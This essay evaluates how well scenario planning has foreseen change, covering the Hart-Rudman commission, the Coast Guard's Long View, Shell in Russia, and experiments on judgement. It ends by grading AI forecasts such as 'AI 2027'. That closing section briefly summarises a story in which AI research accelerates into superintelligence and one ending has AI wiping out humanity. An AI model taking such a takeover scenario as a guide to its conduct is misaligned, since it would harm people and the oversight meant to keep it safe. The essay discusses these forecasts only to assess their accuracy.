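In *New World Coming* (1999), the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century looked ahead 25 years and concluded that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers." Former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman chaired the commission, which spent two and a half years and $10 million on its work. That sentence, the commission's best known, is a forecast rather than a scenario. Predicting deaths on American soil was fairly safe, since bombers had already killed six people at the World Trade Center in 1993 and 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995. It was bolder to add that the numbers could be large, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people.

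The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* traces how people responded to the commission's work. Hart and the commission's director took the 1999 report to the editorial boards of three leading newspapers and got "some serious yawns". In January 2001 the commission published its final report, with fifty recommendations, including a new agency for homeland security. Congress held about half a dozen brief hearings that touched on the report, and only two senators attended one of them. Hart and Rudman briefed Donald Rumsfeld, Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice, but won no commitment to any of the proposals. In May President Bush asked Vice President Cheney to study the terrorist threat, but Cheney's task force did not start work in earnest until just before the attacks. On 10 September, FBI officials told congressional staff that the country's greatest terrorist threat came from two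 radical animal-rights and environmental groups.

Some politicians who noticed the warning used it to support what they already wanted. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one speaker quoted the sentence about Americans dying on American soil, linked it to weapons of mass destruction, and argued for more defence spending. The speaker's example was missile defence, which could not have stopped hijacked airliners.

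Rudman himself doubted that acting on the report would have stopped the attacks. Even if Congress and the White House had adopted every recommendation at once, he said, "it probably wouldn't have made a difference." That seems right, because the commission had no information about the plot, and the new agency and better coordination it proposed take years to set up. A *Los Angeles Times* reporter defended the thin press coverage, saying that vague warnings of something bad at some point "don't really tell you a lot".

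The report was more useful afterwards. In late 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, much as the commission had suggested, and having a worked-out plan probably helped. The Annenberg Public Policy Center argues that an earlier start would have put planning for an attack and its aftermath months ahead. The center published its account in 2014 to support another of the commission's recommendations, that fewer congressional committees should oversee homeland security, so it had a reason to stress the commission's foresight. But its evidence of neglect comes largely from people who were there.

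### The Coast Guard's Long View

The US Coast Guard had a better chance of benefiting, because the people meant to use its scenarios helped develop them. In *future proofing your strategy with* (2020), an interview with Alison Beard, the researcher Peter Scoblic says that Admiral James Loy, then the head of the Coast Guard, thought in 1998 that it was poorly prepared for change. Its officers were used to reacting to shipwrecks and smugglers. Loy's staff hired consultants and produced Long View, a set of five scenarios of the world in 2020. Groups of officers devised strategies using these scenarios, then checked which strategies would also work in the others.

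The U.S. Coast Guard's *Balkanized America* scenario comes closest to September 2001. In it, terrorism strikes "with frightening frequency, and increasingly close to home", and the United States has withdrawn from world affairs, given up peacekeeping and cut back its federal government. In reality, the United States responded to the 2001 attacks by invading two countries and setting up a large new federal department, which took in the Coast Guard. Like *Global Trends 2015*, the scenario anticipated a growing danger at home but not how forcefully the government would respond.

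Admirers of Long View usually point to "maritime domain awareness", the idea that agencies should combine what they know about ships, cargoes and crews to spot threats before they reach the coast. The U.S. Coast Guard (2013) says this strategy took shape in Long View two years before the attacks and was later adopted by the Navy. McDermott and Kennedy credit the breakthrough to thinking about several futures at once, which they say freed planners from a fixed idea of their mission. Kennedy belongs to the consulting firm that helped run the exercises. The Coast Guard makes a more modest claim, that the idea of comprehensive information sharing came from the Hart-Rudman commission and Long View developed it for use at sea.

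The Coast Guard also acknowledges that its use of Long View's strategies in formal planning was "uneven", mainly because nobody had connected the exercise to the budget. When the attacks came, the service "scrambled" to respond with people and equipment prepared for "a very different world". It kept reservists on duty far longer than they had expected and pushed some small boats and their crews beyond their limits. So Long View gave the service a useful idea to build on once Congress provided money, but it had added few boats or trained crews by the time of the attacks.

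The Coast Guard has repeated the exercise about every four years since 2003, under the name Evergreen. In *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, Scoblic studied how the programme had lasted 23 years and proposed a similar effort across the whole government. However, the link to decisions has stayed weak. A 2020 RAND study, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2022), found that Coast Guard planning activities "generally lack obvious connections" to any systematic foresight. More than 600 people had taken part by 2013, and some said it had changed how they thought, but it is much harder to establish whether it changed what the service bought.

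### Shell in Russia

The most detailed academic study in favour of scenarios is about Shell's gas business on the Russian island of Sakhalin. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) covers the project from 1994 to 2016 and draws on company documents and 26 interviews with managers and outside experts.

He found that Shell's scenarios missed major events, including the Russian government's takeover of the gas company Gazprom, Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports, the break-up of the oil company Yukos, and the environmental charges that Russian officials used to halt Shell's pipelines in 2006. They also missed the rise in the project's cost from $10 billion to $20 billion. But they did include the broader ideas that gas might overtake oil, that pipelines and plants for liquefying gas would be worth more than the gas fields,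 and that President Putin's government might want control.

Vecchiato argues that these ideas helped managers understand the events when they came. In 2003, before starting the expensive second phase, they asked the Russian government for a letter promising to honour Shell's contract. In 2005 they agreed to bring in Gazprom as a partner, and in December 2006, with their permits suspended, Shell and its partners sold Gazprom a majority stake for $7.45 billion. The government dropped its charges, exports began in 2009, and by 2011 the project was making $4 billion a year. ExxonMobil, which ran the neighbouring project, refused to sell its gas to Gazprom at the low Russian price and was still unable to export it in 2017.

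This explanation is reasonable, but others fit the same facts. After Yukos's owner was arrested in 2003, Shell's managers could have concluded from the newspapers that they needed a Russian partner. The scenarios also covered both sides of each question. In one Russian scenario the new government welcomed foreign investors, and in another it turned nationalist, so one of them was likely to look useful later. The comparison with ExxonMobil also covers only two companies. ExxonMobil exported no gas but kept its whole stake and continued to run its project, while Shell gave up control and half its stake.

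Vecchiato also includes a quotation that counts against his conclusion. A senior manager said that the scenarios of the early 1990s, when Shell was making its first investments on Sakhalin, "increased our confidence" that the opening of the Russian market was irreversible. Managers later had to abandon that belief.

The study ends in 2016, when the partnership with Gazprom still looked like a success. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, Shell announced that it would leave, and Putin transferred the project to a new Russian company. Shell wrote off nearly $4 billion across all its Russian businesses. Investors had already received years of profit, so the project may still have been worthwhile, but any judgement of how well Shell prepared depends heavily on the year the study ends.

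### Company results

Comparing many companies avoids some of these problems. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum published the best-known comparison in 2018. In 2008 they had assessed how much foresight each of about 80 large companies needed, given how complex and changeable its business was, and how well developed its foresight work was. They called a company "vigilant" if its practice matched its need. When they checked the results in 2015, the vigilant companies were 33% more profitable than the average, and the growth in their market value was 200% higher.

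Managers described their foresight work seven years before anyone knew which companies would do well, so later success could not have biased their descriptions. But companies were not assigned to do foresight at random. A well-run company probably does more of it and also earns more for other reasons, such as better products or a strong market position. Rohrbeck and Kum also measured much more than scenarios, including how companies scanned for new developments and passed the information on. Their result suggests that alert companies do better, but it provides little evidence about whether writing scenarios makes a company alert.

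Before this study, there was almost no research of this kind. The RAND researchers who reviewed 52 works for the European Environment Agency in 2009 found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about scenarios. Only one of the works, by Phelps and colleagues in 2001, compared the results of companies that used scenarios with those of companies that did not. It covered two British industries, water supply and computer consulting. In their main text, the reviewers report that scenario use was associated with higher profits in both industries, but in the bibliography they describe the results for water companies as "mixed" and say that the consultancies did less well on measures related to customers than on profit.

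Other studies in the review measured how people felt about the exercise. In one, participants rated their own conversation skills higher after a scenario project than before it. At workshops in southern California, water managers compared ordinary scenarios with probability forecasts and with a computer-based method of finding the conditions under which a plan would fail. They found the ordinary scenarios easiest to understand and explain, but said they provided less of the information needed for planning. The reviewers found no study that had checked afterwards whether organisations using scenarios had chosen plans that held up better.

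### Experiments on judgement

Laboratory experiments can test the narrower question of how reading a scenario affects a person's judgement of what is likely. A vivid, detailed story generally makes an event seem more probable, even though adding details cannot make the story as a whole more probable.

In an experiment at a 1982 conference, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding a cause to a scenario can make professional forecasters rate it as more likely. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the forecasters who judged it gave it a probability about three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for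 the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on some of the political experts in his long study of forecasting. Specialists on Canada, for example, judged how likely it was that the country would hold together or that Quebec would leave. They then worked through more detailed ways each outcome could happen and judged again. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another cannot add up to more than one, but after the exercise the experts' probabilities did. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory and were usually his better forecasters. Their willingness to consider other views seems to have led them to find too many scenarios plausible.

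A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a manager is thinking about the oil price in five years' time:

| Price per barrel | Before reading | After reading a story about each | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $50 | 20% | 40% | 28% |
| $50 to $90 | 50% | 55% | 38% |
| Above $90 | 30% | 50% | 34% |
| Total | 100% | 145% | 100% |

The story about a high price has three steps: a war in the Gulf, a long closure of shipping routes, and too little spare production elsewhere. If each step has a 60% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a chance of about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But each step on its own sounds more likely than not, so the manager comes away thinking that a high price has about an even chance. The other two stories have a similar effect. Someone who bet at the manager's odds would pay $1.45 for three tickets, one for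 each story, and exactly one ticket would pay out a dollar.

Rescaling the figures to add up to 100% fixes the arithmetic but doesn't undo the change in judgement. The probability given to the middle price has fallen from 50% to 38%, although the manager has learned no new facts about oil. The less likely outcomes have gained most because the manager had hardly pictured them before.

For *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental to Judgmental Demand Forecasts and Production Decisions* (2019), Paul Goodwin and colleagues showed participants figures for past demand and asked them to forecast future demand and decide how much to produce. Some participants also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, and they made worse forecasts and worse production decisions than the others. One likely reason is that the scenarios drew their attention away from the past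 figures, which were the better guide.

Practitioners reply that scenarios should be judged instead by whether they widen the range of futures people take seriously, and most tell users not to attach probabilities at all. Paul Schoemaker's experiments from 1993, which the European Environment Agency's reviewers summarise, give this view some support. People who used scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Since people usually give ranges that are much too narrow, wider ones should contain the true value more often. Schoemaker accepts that stories make events seem too likely, and proposes using that bias to counter people's neglect of what they find hard to imagine and their habit of staying close to their first guess.

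Critics of the experiments also object that they are unlike real exercises. Vecchiato points out that most of them tested students and all of them used scenarios only once, whereas Shell's managers argued about theirs with colleagues for years. The objection is fair. Long discussion may well correct some of the errors, but it could also strengthen them, as Shell's early confidence in Russia suggests. Nobody has yet run the experiment over several years with working managers.

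The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because widening the range of outcomes people consider and estimating a probability are different tasks. A story helps a company take $100 oil seriously enough to check whether it could survive it, which doesn't require a probability. Deciding how much to pay for protection against $100 oil does require one, and a story tends to inflate it. Managers who want to do both can write down their probabilities before they read the scenarios. If they later want to raise one, they should have to explain which other outcome has become less likely and why.

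## Which methods missed which changes

A scenario can prepare people for a change only if it includes that change. The table covers twelve large changes since 2000 and the four ways of building scenarios.

A cell reads "worked through" if a scenario or a passage in the main text includes the change at roughly its real scale and explains how it could happen. "Listed only" means the exercise mentions the change, or a milder version, without explaining how it could happen. A question mark means a reasonable reader could rate the change one step higher or lower. An asterisk marks a change outside the IPCC's subject, so leaving it out was not a fault.

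The council's column uses the 2000 edition of *Global Trends*, because the 1997 edition has no scenario set and the council wrote the 2004 edition after the attacks and the invasion of Iraq. Shell's column uses the 1998, 2001 and 2002 scenario sets, but the 2002 set came too late to count for the attacks. The column for *The Long Boom* uses both the essay and the book.

| Change | Workshops and extrapolation (intelligence council) | Contrasting stories (Shell) | Preferred future with a list of dangers (*The Long Boom*) | Storylines and models (IPCC) |
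|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 2001 | Listed only ? | Absent | Listed only | Absent* |
| Invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent* |
| Crash of 2008 | Listed only | Worked through ? | Absent | Absent |
| Speed of China's rise | Listed only ? | Listed only ? | Worked through ? | Listed only ? |
| Arab uprisings | Listed only | Listed only ? | Absent | Absent* |
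| Smartphones and social media | Listed only | Worked through ? | Listed only | Absent* |
| Shale oil and gas | Absent | Listed only | Absent | Worked through ? |
| Cheap solar power | Listed only | Worked through ? | Absent ? | Worked through ? |
| Turn against free trade | Worked through ? | Listed only ? | Listed only | Worked through ? |
| Pandemic of 2020 | Listed only | Absent | Listed only | Absent |
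| Russia's wars on Ukraine | Absent | Absent | Listed only | Absent* |
| Machine learning | Absent | Listed only | Listed only ? | Absent* |

All eight "worked through" cells are doubtful. Shell's *People Power* has a Wall Street crash and a world slump, but cheap Japanese exports help to cause them. *The Long Boom* makes China's economy the largest in the world by 2020, which is right by purchasing power but wrong at market exchange rates. The council's *Regional Competition* has trade barriers and quarrels over markets for high technology, but in it Europe and East Asia are resisting American dominance, whereas in reality the United States took the lead. The IPCC's A2 family assumes self-reliant regions that trade little but gives almost no political explanation of how they became so. One group of A1 scenarios moves quickly from conventional oil and gas to abundant unconventional supplies,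 which is close to the shale boom, but delegates at Kathmandu merged it with a coal-heavy group, and most readers never saw it separately.

Shell and the National Intelligence Council each anticipated part of the change that social media brought. In *People Power*, people with shared views find one another across borders, public opinion can turn on an issue very quickly, and politicians and campaigners learn to manipulate it. In the 2002 booklet, Shell added that protest movements could appear unexpectedly, "organised with lightning speed and minimal expense". But in Shell's imagined Manila of 2005, shoppers walk to a "cybershop" and wait their turn at one of a dozen computers. The council did expect hand-held gadgets to bring wireless internet access almost everywhere, but it didn't consider how people would use them to influence one another's opinions.

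Shell has three "worked through" cells and the council has one, but Shell also had more chances to be right, with six scenarios across three sets. The differences between the columns are too small and too doubtful to support a ranking, so it is more useful to ask how each kind of miss happened.

### How the authors missed them

In 1998 Shell's planners assumed that every country would have to open its economy fully. Shell wrote of its scenario *The New Game* that "No country can be half in and half out of this game", and that countries that stay out find it harder and harder to join. The world of its *People Power* scenario is rougher, but the outcome is much the same. China and India try to keep their capital controls, but people use electronic money to evade them.

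China remained only partly integrated into the world economy for the next quarter of a century. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the world's largest exporter in 2009, but kept its capital controls and huge state-owned companies. American politicians later cited that combination as a main reason for tariffs. Both scenarios ruled out that combination, so a manager who compared them would not have learned that it was possible.

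Shell's 1998 book covers other changes outside its stories, in separate "shock boxes" for improbable events with a high impact. One box describes deflation, a general fall in prices. Debts become heavier in real terms, borrowers default, banks get into trouble, families owe more than their homes are worth, and central banks can do little because interest rates are already near zero. This is a fair description of the United States in 2009, except that the fall in consumer prices was small and brief. Shell printed the box in the middle of its story about a world recession in 2002–03, but gave that recession other causes, mainly trade barriers and tight money. A story that combined the two would have described 2008 better than any in the table.

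The National Intelligence Council correctly expected China's economy to grow but underestimated how fast. It had quoted growth of 7% a year or more, and by early 2011 the economy had already reached the size that 7% implied for 2015. The council listed the obstacles to growth in detail: China had to restructure its state companies, clean up its banks and cut the government payroll in half. It gave no comparable list of reasons why growth might beat expectations, and covered that possibility only with the words "or more". Forecasters who look mainly for things that could slow a trend will usually underestimate growth if the trend holds.

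The academics who later reviewed the first four editions noticed the same habit. According to the National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, they also thought the word "trends" in the titles suggested more continuity than change.

The council's experts also had a lot in common. The National Intelligence Council lists thirteen major conferences that fed into the 2000 report, and gives a location outside the United States for only one, in London. The conference on the media and the internet in the Middle East took place at the National Defense University in Washington. The council then wrote that the internet would remain confined to a small elite in the region because of its cost, poor infrastructure and "cultural obstacles", although Tunisia had already begun opening public internet centres. In the same sentence, the council said that new technology would probably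 destabilise the region by raising expectations and weakening governments' control of information. Its experts were right about this effect but badly underestimated how many people would be online. If more participants had lived in Cairo or Tunis, they might have questioned the prediction that only a small elite would use the internet.

Forecasts also reflected the mood of the year in which they were written. In December 2000, three months before the United States entered a recession, the National Intelligence Council wrote that the world economy's capacity to correct itself "will remain strong". It gave three recent examples: the quick rebound from the crisis of 1997–98, the small effect of a tripling in oil prices, and the successful handling of the "Y2K" computer problem. The council was using three lucky escapes in three years, all during an American boom, to support a judgement about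 the next fifteen years.

Shell had reasoned in a similar way in 1998. It listed "dogs that didn't bark", meaning disasters that had not happened, such as a collapse of China or a nuclear war, and suggested that the world might be getting better at learning.

### What the sets said about artificial intelligence

The scenario sets contain very little about artificial intelligence, although it was in the news at the time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, two months before "The Long Boom" appeared.

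In 2000, the National Intelligence Council wrote a chapter on science and technology that didn't mention artificial intelligence. It focused on information technology, biotechnology, new materials and nanotechnology. The council noted that few people in 1985 had predicted the profound impact of information technology, and admitted that what it did not know about the technological revolution was "staggering". But it expected the next fifteen years to bring mostly faster and cheaper versions of technologies that were already prominent.

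The closest match is in Shell's *The New Game*, where Japanese companies take the lead in software in 2009 after finding ways to automate the production of complex code. As a result, demand for skilled workers falls, especially in computing, while demand for plumbers and nurses rises, narrowing the pay gap between the two groups. Elsewhere in the scenario, "highly educated information scientists" face competition from automated processes, and people with no technical education become successful chief executives.

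Programming assistants based on machine learning reached the market in 2021, twelve years after Shell's date, and American companies led their development. Shell's idea about who would lose was unusual for 1998, when most people expected automation to threaten factory and clerical workers. But the passage is only a few sentences long, and Shell did not explain how the Japanese companies had done it or what else such software could do, so a manager could hardly have planned around it.

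*The Long Boom* forecast reliable automatic translation by 2020, which machine learning largely delivered between major languages. In the IPCC's B1 storyline, economies shift towards services and information, which the modellers expected to reduce the use of materials. They had no reason to consider machine learning in 2000, when computers used little of the world's electricity.

### Could anyone have seen these changes coming?

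A more forgiving explanation is that nobody could have foreseen most of them. Bobby W. (2019) makes a similar argument in *The Limits of Prediction*, published in the CIA's journal. Intelligence analysts are good at projecting the present a short way into the future, but even the most experienced do no better than chance at forecasting a break from the norm, something wholly new, or longer-term change. They can describe conditions that make an upheaval more likely, but not when it will happen. For example, they could see that the Middle East was volatile, but not that a Tunisian street vendor would set himself on fire and start a regional revolt. A senior analyst once told Bobby W. that even sitting in a foreign country's cabinet meeting would not reveal what that country was going to do.

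This is convincing about dates, but a scenario set only needs to include the kind of change that happened, with some account of its causes. By the end of 2000, people had warned in print of at least six of the twelve changes.

The most awkward warning for the council concerned the September 11 attacks. In September 1999 the research division of the Library of Congress gave the council a report on the psychology of terrorists. It suggested that al-Qaeda suicide bombers could crash an aircraft full of explosives into the Pentagon, the White House or the CIA's headquarters. *Global Trends 2015*, which the council published fifteen months later, does not name al-Qaeda. The Hart-Rudman commission had also warned of mass deaths on American soil.

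Brooksley Born came close to anticipating the financial crisis. As head of the US agency that regulates futures markets, she proposed in 1998 to look into derivatives traded privately between banks, but Congress stopped her. Derivatives of that kind brought down the insurer AIG in 2008, and the government had to rescue it. The economist Dani Rodrik warned in *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997) that open trade was weakening the position of less skilled workers and could provoke a backlash.

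Shell told its staff in 1998 that most studies had found little effect of trade on wage inequality, but that some economists expected a greater impact as the world became more integrated. Shell concluded from this possibility, more optimistically, that poor countries would catch up with rich ones. Economists later estimated that Chinese imports had eliminated about two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011.

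The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons, because it could not otherwise deter a Russian attack. Laurie Garrett's *The Coming Plague* (1994) described how new diseases could spread through crowded cities and air travel. Ray Kurzweil forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. *Wired*, which had published "The Long Boom", ran an essay in April 2000 in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that intelligent machines could displace people.

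These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because correct warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known. Many confident warnings from the same years were wrong. In *Scientific American* in March 1998, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted the end of cheap oil and expected world production to start falling within ten years. Oil prices did rise, but production did not begin the decline they expected. A planner who considered every serious warning of the late 1990s would have needed hundreds of scenarios, and nobody could have told them which few to keep.

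Some misses are therefore excusable, and shale is probably the best example. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, worked out a cheap way to crack the rock only in 1997 and 1998, and few people outside the gas industry noticed. Failing to foresee the smartphone, at least in the form it took, is also excusable. It is much harder to excuse the council for leaving out a threat described in a report it had ordered, or Shell for dropping a scenario of resistance that it had already written.

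Bobby W. also cites a finding that weakens the case for unpredictability, because it traces errors to a habit that analysts can change. In 1983 a panel set up by the director of the CIA studied intelligence estimates that preceded major surprises. The panel blamed the worst errors on analysts who had forecast only one outcome and relied on the prevailing view, which gave them a "prejudice toward continuity". Fourteen years after the panel reported, the council published *Global Trends 2010* with a single "most likely" outlook and no scenarios.

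### Method or outlook

Shell and the council changed their views of the world much more than their methods. Shell kept roughly the same method throughout, but it included resistance to globalisation in its 1992 scenarios, left it out in 1995 and 1998, and brought it back in 2005. In 2000 the council expected world growth to return to the high levels of the 1960s. In 2004, again drawing on workshops and expert opinion, it expected only about 3% a year.

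The council, Shell, and Schwartz and Leyden used different methods in the same few years but shared two mistakes. All of them expected growing wealth to loosen the Communist Party's hold on China, and none imagined that the United States would invade and occupy two countries. If the methods were at fault, the mistakes should have varied more.

The method seems to have mattered more for how thoroughly authors treated an idea than for whether they had it. In 1998 Shell covered the collapse of the warm Atlantic current in a shock box, next to its story of storms on the American coast. Five years later Schwartz co-wrote a Pentagon study that traced the effects of such a collapse year by year. The science behind the two was similar, but a defence planner could use only the Pentagon study.

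Some methods also hide certain changes because of their format. The IPCC published its figures in ten-year steps, so even a severe two-year slump would hardly show. Schwartz and Leyden gave each of their ten spoilers only a sentence or two, which was too little to work through any of them.

This evidence is thin, partly because the four columns are not independent. Current or former Shell planners helped to write both the IPCC's scenarios and *The Long Boom*. Shell also took figures on European energy companies from Cambridge Energy Research Associates, and according to the National Intelligence Council, Daniel Yergin of that firm commented on the final draft of the council's 2000 report. Both Shell and the council expected energy to stay cheap. They may not have got that view from the firm, since most of the oil industry shared it. But because they had an adviser in common, their shared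 mistake is weaker evidence than the same mistake made by two independent exercises.

A better test would have different people use the same method in the same year. The US Coast Guard came close to providing one in 1998 and 1999, when its officers and their consultants also wrote contrasting stories about 2020. One of their stories included frequent terrorism close to home, which neither of Shell's 1998 scenarios did. Coast Guard officers work on threats to American harbours, while Shell's planners were concerned with markets. This is only one comparison, but it also suggests that the people mattered more than the method.

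### Wider sets, probabilities and outside critics

If four scenarios leave out too much, an obvious remedy is to write more. Workshops usually produce three to five. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that writes them instead. An analyst describes the countries involved, their present relations and the events that could change them. The program then looks for every different ending it can reach in a fixed number of events and returns one scenario for each, without favouring likely or familiar endings. The paper calls the evidence that scenario planning counters bias "mixed".

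They tested the program on the recent past. They chose six countries, which form fifteen pairs, and used a database of news reports to describe relations between them as of 1 January 2021. Any combination of the fifteen pairs could be at war, which gives 32,768 possibilities. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight scenarios, and five of the pairs go to war in at least one of them. Three wars broke out among the six countries by the start of 2026, all between pairs in that group of five.

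Five pairs picked at random would have had only about a 2% chance of including all three. Random choice is a weak comparison, because anyone who read the news in January 2021 knew which countries were enemies. Abdelwahed and colleagues also ran the test after the wars had happened, so hindsight may have influenced their choice of countries. A fairer comparison would be a list of the five most hostile pairs, drawn up by someone who didn't know the outcome.

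Their other test, also starting from January 2021, concerned shipping routes. The Suez scenarios included the blocking of the canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. Each set had only three outcomes, such as a closed route, diverted ships or both, so almost any serious disruption would have matched one of them.

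Wider sets also don't correct assumptions that all the scenarios share. The program can only combine events that the analyst has entered, so if nobody enters a pandemic, no scenario will contain one. The IPCC had the same problem with its 40 scenarios, all of which overestimated sulphur emissions. A large set is also harder to use. Bobby W. warns that a "laundry list" of scenarios, without a judgement of how likely each one is, will only confuse policymakers. An internal CIA review in 1969 similarly recommended presenting a few alternatives, usually with some indication of their relative likelihood.

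The evidence for probability forecasts is better, but most of it covers short periods. From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events. About an hour of training made their forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. Most questions were settled within a year.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), which covers the period of these scenarios, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at judging which borders would change. Probabilities over such periods can therefore be informative on some subjects, and the study could identify which only because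 the experts had given probabilities rather than just stories.

Assigning probabilities would have exposed some of the council's overconfidence, especially about growth. It would not have added the invasion of Iraq to the scenarios, because people can only give odds on something they have thought of. A partial remedy is to ask the group how likely it is that the future will resemble none of its scenarios. A group that answers 60% learns that its set is too narrow, even if it can't yet say what is missing.

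Bobby W. suggests another way to find missing events, which is to assume a surprising outcome has happened and work backwards to its causes. A group that did this in 2000 with American troops in Baghdad would have had to ask what could put them there, and a large terrorist attack is a fairly natural answer. The result should include signs to watch for, which analysts and policymakers review together from time to time. The article doesn't test whether this works better than ordinary scenario writing.

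Outside critics could supply ideas the authors had not thought of, provided they were really outsiders. The National Intelligence Council showed its draft to outside experts in October 2000, two months before publication, and named five of them. Richard Cooper had chaired the council when it produced the previous edition, Joseph Nye had chaired it before him, and James Steinberg had been deputy national security adviser until that summer. They could find errors but were unlikely to question the outlook they shared with the authors.

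The academics who later reviewed the series were more distant from it, and they did identify the National Intelligence Council's habit of assuming that the United States would stay at the centre. According to the council, they also suggested war games and simulations to explore how countries might behave at a tipping point. The council left readers to judge how well the next edition answered their criticisms. Nobody has compared reviewed and unreviewed scenario sets to see which did better.

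A laboratory experiment published in 2001 gives some support to using real opponents. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters led their groups to more original ideas. To use real opponents in 2000, the council would have had to invite someone like Rodrik or Mearsheimer to the first workshop, where the participants chose the drivers, rather than wait for comments on a finished draft.

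## How far the record bears on today's AI scenarios

AI trajectory scenarios describe how AI capabilities and their effects develop over the coming years. Some tell one detailed, dated story, as Schwartz and Leyden did in "The Long Boom", and others present several contrasting futures, as Shell and the IPCC did. Two of the dated AI stories are now old enough to check in part.

### Dated stories and contrasting sets

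Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then treated it as fact and wrote the history of 2023 that would follow from it, and continued year by year to 2026. An author who works this way soon notices any event that nothing earlier in the history would cause.

Kokotajlo and four co-authors used much the same method for "AI 2027", which they published in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. They ran about 25 exercises in which people played the parts of governments and companies, and took comments from more than a hundred readers. They also published separate forecasts for the main steps, such as the growth of computing power.

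In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, trains AI to do AI research. By March 2027 it has a system that programs better than the best humans, and copies of it speed up work on the next system. By the end of the year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China race each other and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down in time and a small group of people keeps control.

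The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios of 2030 in late 2023. Its staff and outside experts chose five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how widely people use it, and combined them in different ways. The US intelligence council had built its four futures in a similar way in 1999. The OECD published four scenarios to 2030 in early 2026. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Neither the UK office nor the OECD gave its scenarios probabilities.

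According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, practitioners expect the scenarios in a set to differ in structure rather than just vary one base case. The British set meets that standard better than the OECD's. The two endings of "AI 2027" barely meet it, because they share every event until the autumn of 2027.

Readers can't judge the two official sets of scenarios until 2030, but they can already rule out one British scenario. In *AI Disappoints*, the best systems of 2030 are only slightly better than those of 2023, but the models of late 2026 are already far better than those of 2023. The OECD's scenarios cover such a wide range that the pace of progress can hardly fall outside it, as with the IPCC's 40 emissions scenarios. Their value will depend on how well they describe the consequences of each pace.

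### The story from 2021

*Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-authored "AI 2027", so this is a friendly review. In Kokotajlo's story, the United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI first beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

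Fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to become popular and companies to spend far more on training them. His most impressive prediction was the chip controls, because they were a government decision and no trend pointed to them. A chipmaker who read his story in 2021 would have had a reason to prepare for export controls, though the date was wrong by more than a year and a half. His miss on propaganda had little to do with the technology, since AI could write propaganda cheaply by 2023 but changed politics less than he had expected.

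### Grading "AI 2027"

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the first full grading of the scenario, is a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project. For each numerical prediction, it estimates how fast reality was moving compared with the story. A value of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The table shows four of the predictions.

| Prediction | In "AI 2027" | What happened |
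|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The software score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Averaged by category, progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% of the story's pace. A plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the category average was chosen to keep that subject from dominating.

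They graded themselves more generously on another item. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is how long skilled people take to do the task. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so a check against the original text should use 0.66.

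The authors also rated most of the story's descriptions of 2025 as accurate. AI agents did become useful to programmers while remaining unreliable, and consumer versions did struggle to attract users. Some of this was easy to get right because, as the authors conceded, their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, checks the AI 2027 scenario's forecast for a test in which AI operates a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September 2025, three percentage points below the forecast and about a month late. Another system reached 70% a few days later. The original test had become obsolete by then, so the comparison uses a revised version.

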